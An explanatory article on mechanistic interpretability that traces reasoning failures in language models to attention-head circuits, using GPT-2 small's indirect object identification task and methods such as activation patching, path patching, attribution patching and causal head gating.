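# Tracing reasoning failures in language models to internal circuits

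## What a reasoning circuit is, with one worked example

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. When a language model answers a reasoning question wrongly, the error may come from one identifiable part of its computation. The model may miss how two items relate, compare them wrongly, fail to rule out a wrong candidate, or compute the right answer internally but not output it. Researchers look for the parts that carry out these steps, then test whether changing those parts corrects the answer.

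Most of the evidence comes from small and mid-sized models with publicly available weights, working on short prompts with one-word answers. One of the most closely studied cases is a sentence completion task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 124 million parameters. It is much smaller than current models, but researchers know its internal steps on this task in unusual detail.

### The parts of a transformer

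Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small). Its layers then add to these vectors in sequence. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because every layer reads from it and adds its result back, while the stream itself does no processing. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless something removes it.

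Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head puts weights on that position and the ones before it, and copies information from the positions with high weights. Researchers say the head "attends to" those positions. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Researchers label a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

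Elhage and colleagues showed that an attention head divides into two halves that can be studied separately. The query-key part determines where the head looks. The output-value part determines what it copies from there. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. Leaving out some scaling and normalisation, the head adds this to position i:

Σ_j A_ij · W_OV · x_j, where the weights A_ij are the softmax over j of x_i · W_QK · x_j

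Training fixes the two matrices, W_QK and W_OV. W_QK scores how well a "query" from the current position matches a "key" from each available position, and the softmax turns those scores into weights that sum to one. W_OV determines what each position contributes, which is then scaled by that position's weight. So a head can contribute to an error by attending to the wrong word, even if it copies that word correctly, or by copying the wrong information from the right word.

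After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because every head adds to the same stream, researchers can ask how far each head shifted the output towards one word rather than another. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the right word's logit minus the wrong word's. A difference of zero means the two words are equally likely, and a difference of 3.56 means the right word is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

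### Circuits and the four stages

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition most later work builds on. It treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and their interactions as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph. To test a circuit, the researchers leave its nodes running and ablate the rest. Ablation means removing a component's contribution, here by replacing it with its average value over sentences of the same form with unrelated names. If the circuit run this way behaves much like the full model, it has high faithfulness.

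Reasoning circuits often perform four functions. Relation recognition represents the connection between two items, such as "is the author of" or "is the same name as". Comparison tests whether items match, differ or stand in a given order. Gating uses the result of a comparison or condition to let one candidate through and suppress the others. Payload transfer moves the selected content, the payload, to the position where the model produces its answer.

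These four stages are a way to sort research findings, and a network need not have a separate part for each, since one head may serve two stages or a dozen heads may share one. Terms also vary between papers: "binding" often covers what is here called relation recognition, "matching" covers comparison, and "transport", "moving" or "copying" covers payload transfer.

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that an attention head's role can depend on what the other heads are doing. The study fitted an adjustable multiplier to the output of every attention head in four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, then sorted the heads into those that helped a task, those that interfered with it and those that made no difference. It repeated the fit from ten random starting points. About 84% of heads counted as helping or interfering in at least one run,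 but on syntax and commonsense questions, fewer than 5% of heads in most models helped in every run. Roles were more consistent in mathematics, where up to 38% of heads helped in every run. A label such as "gating head" therefore describes what a head does on a given task with the rest of the model in a given state.

A much smaller experiment suggests that the division still reflects a real difference. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports on toy models for a simplified version of the GPT-2 task, with a vocabulary of six names. With no attention layer, the model gave each name a probability of one in six. With a single attention head, it could do no better than give about one half to each of the two names in the prompt. The head copied names well, so payload transfer worked, but it attended about equally to both names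 because gating was missing.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". "John" is the subject of the second clause and "Mary" is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. A simple way to solve it is to list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

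Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts of this kind from 15 templates. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject on 99.3% of them, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. It gave the correct name an average probability of 49%, and much of the rest went to words other than the two names. Working backwards from the output, the researchers swapped internal values between runs on different sentences to see which heads mattered. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups, which reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference.

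The computation starts at the second "John", where Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and copy information about its position. A second route detects the repetition indirectly. Previous Token Heads record, at the word "went", that the word before it was "John". Induction Heads at the second "John" then match the current name against that record and attend to "went". Both routes add information to the residual stream at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where.

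Relation recognition and comparison are hard to separate here because the relation is sameness. The query-key part of a Duplicate Token Head compares tokens, matching "John" to "John", and the output-value part then records that relation.

The S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) then do the gating. They work at the final position, after "to", and on average put about half their attention on the second "John". They copy the mark from that "John" to the final position, where it alters the queries of the heads that will choose a name, so those heads attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads copy separate signals for the identity of the repeated name ("avoid John") and its position ("avoid the name in that slot").

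To compare the strength of the two signals, they used activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another. They replaced the outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads, out of 144 heads in the model, with outputs from altered sentences, so that one signal or both pointed at the wrong name. The logit difference was close to 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is +1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted, and t is +1, 0 or −1 for a correct, unrelated or inverted name signal. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal. With both signals inverted, the logit difference fell to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

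In the last step, Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and write "Mary" into the output. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers fed a large set of names through the heads' output-value parts. The input name was among the top five output tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A Name Mover's query-key part belongs to gating, because the selection takes effect there, and its output-value part belongs to payload transfer.

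Negative Name Movers, one of two further groups that complicate this picture, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. This seems counterproductive on this task, and Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later examined one of the two Negative Name Movers, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. If earlier layers already predict a word that has appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. In "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict another "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output. In the John and Mary sentence, the copied word is the right answer, so suppressing it hurts the model's performance.

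When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, the Backup Name Movers, had taken over. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to compensate for missing parts because it was trained with dropout, which switches components off at random. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the recovery to a simpler cause, which is that the Negative Name Movers have less to suppress when no Name Movers are predicting "Mary". They also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout.

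Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and dispute that anything switches on. They gradually reduced the signal from two Name Movers, whereas earlier studies had removed it entirely, and measured ten later heads that the change could reach. Seven responded in proportion to the reduction, and all seven already opposed the Name Movers in the intact model. On this account, ablation releases opposition that was already present. Ten heads on one task is a small sample, and three did not fit the pattern. But the result agrees with the original study's observation that four of the eight Backup Name Movers behaved much like ordinary Name Movers before any ablation.

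| Head group | Heads | What they do in the example | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that "John" came before it | Relation recognition |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Match the second "John" to the first and copy its position | Comparison, relation recognition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Reach the same result through the record at "went" | Comparison, relation recognition |
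| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the later heads away from "John" | Gating |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit | Gating, payload transfer |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit | Works against payload transfer |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names, with more effect once the Name Movers are gone | Payload transfer |

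The table has no MLPs because Wang and colleagues studied only the heads and left every MLP running. This is a real gap, because although ablating any single MLP after the first did little, ablating all the later ones together took the logit difference to −1.1, so the model then favoured "John".

Other models depend on different types of heads for the same task. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, sorted heads by what they attend to in three models with about a billion active parameters each, and ablated one type at a time. Removing the most important type cut accuracy by 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B (previous-token heads), 32 in OLMo 1B (the S-Inhibition type), and 18 in OLMoE 1B-7B (the Name Mover type). Xu also reports that GPT-2 small ranks the right name first on only 57% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' 99.3%. Zhang,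 Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found 884 errors in 100,000 prompts built from the standard templates, so Xu's figure looks like the outlier.

Changing the task can affect the circuit as much as changing the model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits found on different versions of the same task. When one version used names and the other used letters, each version's circuit failed on the other version in all three models tested. Across all pairs of versions whose circuits failed in both directions, the two circuits still shared 30 to 48% of their combined connections, compared with 58% for two circuits found on separate halves of the same data.

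### Three ways of failing

Suppose GPT-2 small completes the sentence with "John". This is a natural error if the unmodified model does it, and an induced failure if it happens only after researchers have disabled or altered a component. In either case, at least three different things could have gone wrong.

The model may never have computed the information it needed. If no head detects that "John" occurs twice, the later heads receive no information that distinguishes the two names. The toy model with one attention head always lacks this information. Wang and colleagues brought GPT-2 small closer to this state by removing the three Duplicate Token Heads from their circuit, which cut one of the two routes for detecting the repeated name. The logit difference fell from roughly 3 to 0.60.

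The model can also compute the information but not use it. In this example, the mark on the second "John" would be present in the residual stream but never reach the queries of the Name Movers. Removing the four S-Inhibition Heads causes this failure and leaves a logit difference of 0.24. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from internal activations, could still find the mark. As Nam and colleagues point out, decoding a property from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it.

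In the remaining case, the right signal reaches the output, but a competing signal outweighs it. Contributions to the logits add up, so "Mary" can lose even when the Name Movers work correctly. The Negative Name Movers are a constant source of competition, and removing both from the circuit raised the logit difference to 4.07. Competition can also start earlier. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence repeating the other name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small favoured the subject on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". The S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which would fit two competing "avoid this name" signals, though the researchers say they do not fully understand what happens in these sentences.

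All three failures produce the same output word. The two ablations above disrupted different stages, comparison and gating, but both left the two names with nearly equal scores. Someone who saw only the output could not tell which heads were missing. Removing heads can also leave the answer unchanged. When Xu removed the S-Inhibition heads from OLMoE, the right name still beat the wrong one on nearly every prompt, but its average lead shrank from 3.95 to 0.95.

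Natural errors are no easier to interpret. The published circuit fails to reproduce most of them, so Zhang and colleagues added omitted head outputs back until it reproduced 137 more, then tested which of the restored changes caused the errors. Altered S-Inhibition signals alone were enough to make the original circuit pick the wrong name in 120 of the 137 cases. Altering only the keys that later heads use to find the right name was enough in 35. These counts total 155, so at least 18 of the errors could have come from either change.

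A pattern in the errors may not reveal their cause either. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 prompts and found that its failures clustered on one object. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which "the keys" were being given, against 19 of the other 255. The internal feature that best separated failures from successes was one that automatic labelling tools associate with cryptographic keys. Removing it changed the number of correct answers on those 45 prompts from three to two, which does not support the explanation that the wrong sense of "keys" disrupts the choice of name. The scoring also counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, even in a sensible continuation such as "gave the keys to the landlord", so some of these failures may have nothing to do with confusing John and Mary.

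The cause can also lie outside the layers. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) lists several other places where an output can go wrong, including the splitting of text into tokens, the rule that picks a word from the probabilities, and earlier generated words that feed back into the prompt. It proposes treating a diagnosis like "reasoning failure" as a hypothesis and testing it by changing one thing at a time and comparing the results.

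In the John and Mary sentence, the three kinds of failure should respond differently to changes inside the model. If the model never registered the repetition, supplying the missing mark at the second "John" should bring back "Mary". If the mark was there but went unused, supplying it again at the same place should do nothing, and a repair would have to act on the S-Inhibition Heads or later. If a competitor won, weakening it should be enough. The location of the change matters, because a strong enough push towards "Mary" at the very end would correct all three failures without showing which one had occurred.

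## Methods for locating a computation inside a model

To find out why a model answered "John", researchers need to know what information it held at each point and whether that information affected the answer. Reading an activation can show that information is present. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activation and measure how the output changes.

### Reading what is present

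To train a probe, researchers run the model on many labelled prompts, save the activation at one layer and position, and fit a simple classifier to predict the label from that activation. They then test the classifier on new prompts. In the GPT-2 example, the label could be whether the current name has occurred before. High accuracy shows that the activation contains this information in a form the classifier can extract.

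A probe's success and failure both need careful interpretation. Nam and colleagues note that a simple probe can miss information the model stores in a complicated form, while a powerful one can learn accidental patterns in its training data. A powerful probe might also perform a computation that the model doesn't. For example, given a vector that encodes two names, it could learn to compare them even if the model never does.

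*Patchscopes* (2024) describes a method for using a language model to interpret a model's internal vectors. Researchers take the vector at one position and layer while a model processes a source prompt, then insert it at a chosen position and layer while the same model or another processes a second prompt. If the second prompt asks for a description of whatever is at that position, the generated text indicates what the vector encodes. This, too, is evidence only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The layers after the insertion point also keep computing, so a vector that encodes just a name could produce a description full of facts the model looked up afterwards.

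Attention weights show which words a head reads from, but they don't reliably show which words affect the prediction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers changed attention patterns drastically without changing the predictions, and others in which removing the words with the highest weights often made little difference.

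### Taking information away

Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another in chosen heads. For example, researchers can set the attention score from the final position to the second "John" to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that attention weight zero. If the answer changes, this suggests that it depended on information those heads moved from "John" to the final position. However, the softmax still makes the remaining weights sum to one, so they increase, and this increase may cause part of the change.

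Ablation removes a component's whole contribution, and the result depends on what replaces it. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant, and zero ablation removes that constant along with the information the head carries.

Mean ablation removes only what varies across the prompts in the average and keeps what is constant, so the choice of prompts matters. In every John and Mary sentence, one name occurs twice, and an average over such sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

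Resample ablation replaces a component's value with its value from another input. The model produces such values in normal use, but they can carry misleading information. For example, replacing a Name Mover head's output with its output from a sentence about Alice removes support for "Mary" but also pushes the answer towards "Alice".

If the answer gets worse after an ablation, the component was necessary under those conditions, but the ablation does not show what it contributed. Removing a head that tracks grammar could hurt the answer as much as removing one that carries the name.

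### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching narrows down where a computation happens by using two prompts that differ in one chosen respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while using an Italian version of the sentence finds those that deal with the language.

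Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, which it answers correctly, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, which leads to a different answer, and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved clean one.

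They measure the effect as the share of the lost logit difference that comes back:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, so the recovery is (1.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.7. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it restored the difference to its clean-run value. Recovery can also be below 0 or above 1, and the recoveries of different components need not add up to 1.

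Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can also raise the logit difference by damaging the model. In the invented example, a patch that removed any preference between the two names would move the difference from −2 to 0, for a recovery of 0.4. They recommend checking the two logits separately. They still prefer the logit difference to probability, because the same change in a logit can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring probability can also hide harmful heads. When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than that. As a result, they missed the Negative Name Mover 11.10 when they measured probability, but found it when they measured the logit difference.

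The procedure above is called denoising. It tests whether restoring an activation is sufficient to bring back the right answer. Noising goes the other way, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the two can disagree. Suppose components A and B both feed a third component, C, which determines the answer:

| Patch | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of them |
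|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run (denoising) | Answer stays wrong | Answer returns |
| Corrupt A in the clean run (noising) | Answer breaks | Answer stays right |

Denoising a single component fails to reveal its role when the computation also requires a second component, and noising it fails when either component is enough. Researchers who use only one of these methods can therefore overlook a component that matters.

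Sufficiency is also weak evidence of where a fault began, because a restored component carries the results of every clean computation before it. Restoring a Name Mover's output could bring back "Mary" even if the fault lay in a Duplicate Token Head many layers earlier. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest working from coarse to fine, patching the whole residual stream at each layer and position first, then individual components, then the connections between them.

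### Path patching, and the inputs to a head

Patching a head's output affects everything that comes after it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only what a chosen recipient receives from that head. To find the heads that act directly on the output, they took each head's value from a sentence with three unrelated names and sent it to the logits, while the other attention heads kept their original values. This identified the three Name Movers and the two Negative Name Movers. Path patching can also show whether head A works entirely through head B or acts on the output directly while B only strengthens or offsets its effect. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these two cases.

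Recipients can be as specific as one head's query, its keys or its values, which are the content it copies. Suppose a Name Mover fails to output "Mary". Researchers can take a matching prompt on which it succeeds and restore one input at a time:

- If restoring the query moves attention to "Mary" and brings back the answer, the head was searching for the wrong thing.
- If restoring the keys does so, the names carried wrong or missing labels, and the head could not find the right one. This too is a fault in where the head looks.
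- If the head already attended to "Mary", and restoring the values helps while the attention weights stay fixed, the fault is in what it copies.

Any of these faults may have started earlier, because other components wrote the vectors that the head reads. Wang and colleagues traced the Name Movers' queries back to the four S-Inhibition Heads.

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested the textbook account of induction heads in a two-layer, attention-only model. In this account, an induction head's query depends only on the current word, its keys only on a previous-token head, and its values only on the word it copies. The researchers replaced everything else feeding each of these inputs with activations from unrelated text. A score of 0% meant the account did no better than assuming the induction heads do not matter, and 100% meant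 the prediction loss matched the original model's on every token. The account scored 64% for values, 49% for queries, 53% for keys, and 28% when the researchers tested all three together.

Allowing for first-layer heads that read the word at their own position raised the score to 86% for values and 73% for queries. Keys reached only 56%, which suggests that they also carry information from further back. Even for one of the best-known types of attention head, the standard description covers what the head copies more completely than where it attends.

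*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces the query and key sides of an attention head without a second prompt. The method splits the residual stream into the pieces that earlier components wrote, then removes the most influential pieces until the head's attention to the chosen word falls below a threshold. Because it needs only one run, it can trace a separate circuit for every prompt. However, it tests only whether attention changes, so it explains which words a head attends to but not what the head copies from them.

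### Gradient approximations

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component or connection, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLPs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the output would change if an activation moved slightly. Write z for an activation in the clean run, z′ for the same activation in the corrupted run, and M for the logit difference:

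estimated change in M = (z′ − z) · ∂M/∂z

The estimate multiplies the size of the change by the gradient at the starting point. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this estimate to a connection between two components, using the gradient at the receiving component's input.

The weakness is that the slope at the starting point may be misleading. If M is flat near the clean activation but drops sharply further away, the estimate is close to zero even though a real patch would have a large effect. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore average the slope over several inputs blended from the clean and corrupted prompts, a method called EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

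estimated change in M = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂M/∂z, with each slope taken at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)

Here e and e′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, and k runs from 1 to m. Five steps were enough in their experiments. Either version ranks components worth testing, but actual patching is still needed to confirm that they matter.

### Testing a whole circuit

Once researchers have a ranking, they keep the top connections as a candidate circuit and measure its faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing localisation methods, use this normalised formula:

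faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model. The 87% for the GPT-2 circuit was calculated by dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, without subtracting a baseline.

A faithfulness score near 1 can be misleading, because a circuit may match the full model's performance while leaving out half the helpful heads and all the harmful ones. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two summary scores across many circuit sizes, one that rewards strong performance and one that penalises performing either better or worse than the full model. The ablation method also affects the score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking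 changes in method often shift it significantly.

Hanna and colleagues compared methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For matching verbs to subjects, the circuits from plain EAP had no faithfulness until they included 1,000 connections, while EAP-IG avoided this failure. On indirect object identification, faithfulness levelled off at about 0.6 for both gradient methods and passed 0.8 for exact patching.

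Exact patching does not always give the best results, however. Mueller and colleagues measured the average gap between circuit and full model on the same task, where 0 is best. In GPT-2 small, the gap was 0.02 for exact patching and 0.03 for EAP-IG. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, it was 0.49 for exact patching and 0.02 for EAP-IG. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the difference. Exact patching also scores each connection separately, and removing many together can have quite a different effect. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective approaches in a competition on this benchmark included combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions.

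### Causal head gating

Causal head gating, the method Nam and colleagues used on the Llama 3 models, multiplies each attention head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. The researchers keep the model's weights fixed and tune all the gates together to make the model's predictions as accurate as possible.

A gate near 1 could mean that the head is useful or that its setting makes no difference. To tell these apart, the researchers fit the gates twice from the same starting point. One fit gently pushes every gate towards 1, giving G⁺, and the other pushes them towards 0, giving G⁻. A facilitating head's gate stays near 1 even when pushed towards 0, so its score is G⁻. An interfering head's gate stays near 0 even when pushed towards 1, so its score is 1 − G⁺. An irrelevant head's gate moves whichever way it is pushed, so its score is G⁺ × (1 − G⁻).

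These gates are a measuring tool that researchers attach to the model from outside, and they are unrelated to the gating stage of a reasoning circuit. A facilitating head could have any of the four roles, and the S-Inhibition Heads perform gating whether or not researchers apply this method.

The table gives the results for the three tasks. A head belongs to a category if it scores at least 0.5. The last column gives the range across the four models.

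| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant | Facilitating in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 0.7–1.5% |
| Commonsense | 27.4% | 64.6% | 3.0–18.7% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 18.3–38.3% |

Mathematics uses about twice as large a share of heads as the other tasks. The top of its range in the last column is from the 1-billion-parameter model, and the 8-billion-parameter model's figure is 25.3%. Consistent interference was rare everywhere, at 1.3% of heads or fewer.

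Nam and colleagues switched heads off in order of their scores. Performance fell when they switched off facilitating heads, rose when they switched off interfering ones, and barely changed when they switched off irrelevant ones. So the scores predict causal effects, at least with the other gates at their fitted values, but they do not show what a head computes. Closing a gate is also a zero ablation, so it has the problem described earlier.

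A contrastive version of this method better shows what the heads do. The researchers tuned the gates of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model so that it failed at word tasks when the prompt gave examples but succeeded when it gave an instruction, and then did the reverse. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. With gates that preserved learning from examples, accuracy at forming plurals fell from 98% to 92% when the prompt gave examples, and from 98% to 0% when it gave an instruction. The gates meant to preserve instruction following separated the two abilities less cleanly, as accuracy with instructions fell to 21%. Some heads therefore seem to identify the task, though they may overlap with the heads that carry it out.

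### When another component takes over

In several of these methods, researchers remove a component and check whether the model's answer gets worse. Backup components can take over and keep the answer from getting worse, which made the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small look almost dispensable.

Backup components usually compensate only partly for a removed one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components restored about 70% of the lost contribution, so about 30% of the effect remained visible. But a search that keeps only large effects could still discard the removed component. Removing heads in groups can expose the redundancy, since two heads that do the same job may each look unimportant until both are gone. Testing every group is difficult because there are so many combinations. The heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and far more groups of three.

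Path patching is one way around this. Wang and colleagues were able to measure the Name Movers' direct effect on the logits because they held the other heads at their original values, which kept the backups from compensating. Denoising can also help, since restoring either of two interchangeable components is enough to recover the answer. An ablation that leaves the answer unchanged therefore shows that the model can produce it without that component, but the component may still have contributed in the original run.

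### What the corrupted prompt determines

Patching finds components that respond to the difference between two prompts. If the clean prompt is about Angela Merkel and the corrupted one about Joe Biden, it can find where the model identifies the politician, but it will miss components that register only that the answer is a country. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt a John and Mary sentence. In the version used here, the clean prompt has the names Mary, John and John, in that order:

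| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | Which name is right, and its position |
| John, Mary, Mary | Which name is right, with its position unchanged |
| Mary, John, Alice | Whether a name occurs twice at all |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Everything that depends on the names |

Zhang and Nanda found that patching results depend on which names they changed in the sentence. When they changed the repeated name to the other name, they found one of the three Name Movers by patching single heads and scoring by logit difference. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method.

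Some studies add random noise to a word's token vector instead of swapping in another word, but the noise can disrupt the mechanism under study. The Name Movers normally put more than half their attention on the right name. With noise on the repeated name, they put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs then gave a recovery of only 0.49, compared with 1.04 when the researchers had swapped the name. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words wherever possible.

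*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses no corrupted prompts. It ranks components by the gradient patterns shared by different wordings of the same prompt, and reports results comparable to or better than those of EAP-type methods on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on a chosen contrast, but without one it cannot separate the name's identity from its position.

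Choosing a contrasting prompt is harder for natural errors. The clean run has to come from a different prompt that the model gets right, so patching traces every difference between the two prompts along with the error. If the successful prompt also mentions a different object, an attention head that only registers the object can look like the source of the error.

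## Circuits that recognise and compare relations

In the John and Mary sentence, the only relation is sameness, so the same heads recognise the relation and make the comparison. Studying the two stages separately requires tasks with other relations, such as "is a kind of" or "is greater than". Researchers have mostly traced these circuits on problems the model solves, so the results show where each stage happens when it works. An error could still start somewhere else.

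### Generalized Associative Recall

*Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025; first released in December 2024) introduced a set of test problems called Generalized Associative Recall. A typical prompt is "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of", and the right answer is "animal". The model has to connect the second "Mary" to the first, the first "Mary" to "dog", and "dog" to its category.

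Ni and colleagues describe the problem as a "relational loop" of four items: the first "Mary", "dog", "animal" and the second "Mary". Grammar links each "Mary" to what she has. The other two links are semantic, because "dog" is a kind of "animal" and the two "Marys" are the same. Ni and colleagues argue that the answer is predictable because the loop closes.

The loop also allows harder versions of the problem. If the last sentence is about "the girl", the model has to recognise that Mary is a girl instead of only matching two identical names. If the sentence says that Mary doesn't have a kind of something, the answer becomes "fruit". In a yes-or-no version, the model has to judge whether a complete statement is true. The benchmark has 384 tasks, and each prompt includes one solved example before the question.

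GPT-4 did best of the ten models in the study, with an average accuracy of 71.5%, but even it scored below 40% when a task combined negation with two relations other than sameness. The models did much better on the sub-problems, such as naming the category of a papaya or recalling who owns what. Ni and colleagues measured a gap between the sub-problems and the combined problem of 43% for GPT-4, 43% for Vicuna-7B, 44% for Vicuna-33B and 50% for Llama-3-70B. They conclude that the gap grows with size in the Llama family, which includes the Vicuna models because they are Llama models with extra training on conversations. But size may not be the cause, since the two Vicuna models differ by only one point and the larger jump comes with a newer generation of Llama.

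They also read through 100 wrong completions from each of two models. In 79 of GPT-4's and 88 of Vicuna-33B's, the model had applied the right relation to the wrong candidate, for example by giving the category of John's apple when the question was about Mary's dog. Another 21 of GPT-4's were acceptable synonyms that had been counted as wrong, such as "pet" for "animal". Only six answers, all from Vicuna-33B, were unrelated to any candidate. So these models could usually get from an object to its category, but misidentified which object the question was about.

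### Heads for "true" and "false"

Ni and colleagues traced circuits in Vicuna-33B, which has 60 layers with 52 heads each, on eight tasks that it solved with high accuracy. They used gradient approximations because exact patching would have been too slow. They left minor branches out of the published diagrams.

Relation recognition depends on attention heads called relating heads. These attend from one word to another that has a given relation to it, such as from "fruit" to "apple" or from the second "Mary" to the first. They are a more general form of GPT-2's Duplicate Token Heads, which respond only when the two words are the same.

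A second group of heads does the comparison, using what the relating heads have collected. Two of them, 14.18 and 14.46, respond to true statements, and two others, 15.51 and 14.0, respond to false ones. All four attend from the category word to the person's name. For the statement that Mary has a kind of animal, the steps are roughly these:

1. At "animal", relating heads attend to "dog" and bring in information about the pair Mary and dog.
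2. At the second "Mary", other heads attend to the first "Mary" and to "dog", and bring in the same pair.
3. The true heads form their queries at "animal" and their keys at "Mary". Because both contain the same pair, they match, and the heads write a "true" signal at "animal".

If the statement contains "fruit", the first step brings in John and apple. The two pairs then differ, and the false heads respond. Later components move the signal to the final position, where an MLP in layer 36 pushes the output towards "Yes" or "No".

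The comparison heads are shared across more relations than the relating heads are. Head 14.18, a comparison head, appears in both the completion and yes-or-no circuits for cities and countries, objects and uses, and objects and categories. Only one relating head, 7.39, appears in all three completion circuits.

To test the true and false heads, Ni and colleagues forced the group that matched the right answer to attend to the name and switched off the other group. Average accuracy on three yes-or-no tasks rose by 17 percentage points in Vicuna-7B, 14 in Vicuna-13B and 6 in Vicuna-33B, using the corresponding heads in each model. This is evidence that the heads affect the answer, but the method isn't a practical repair because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose which heads to strengthen.

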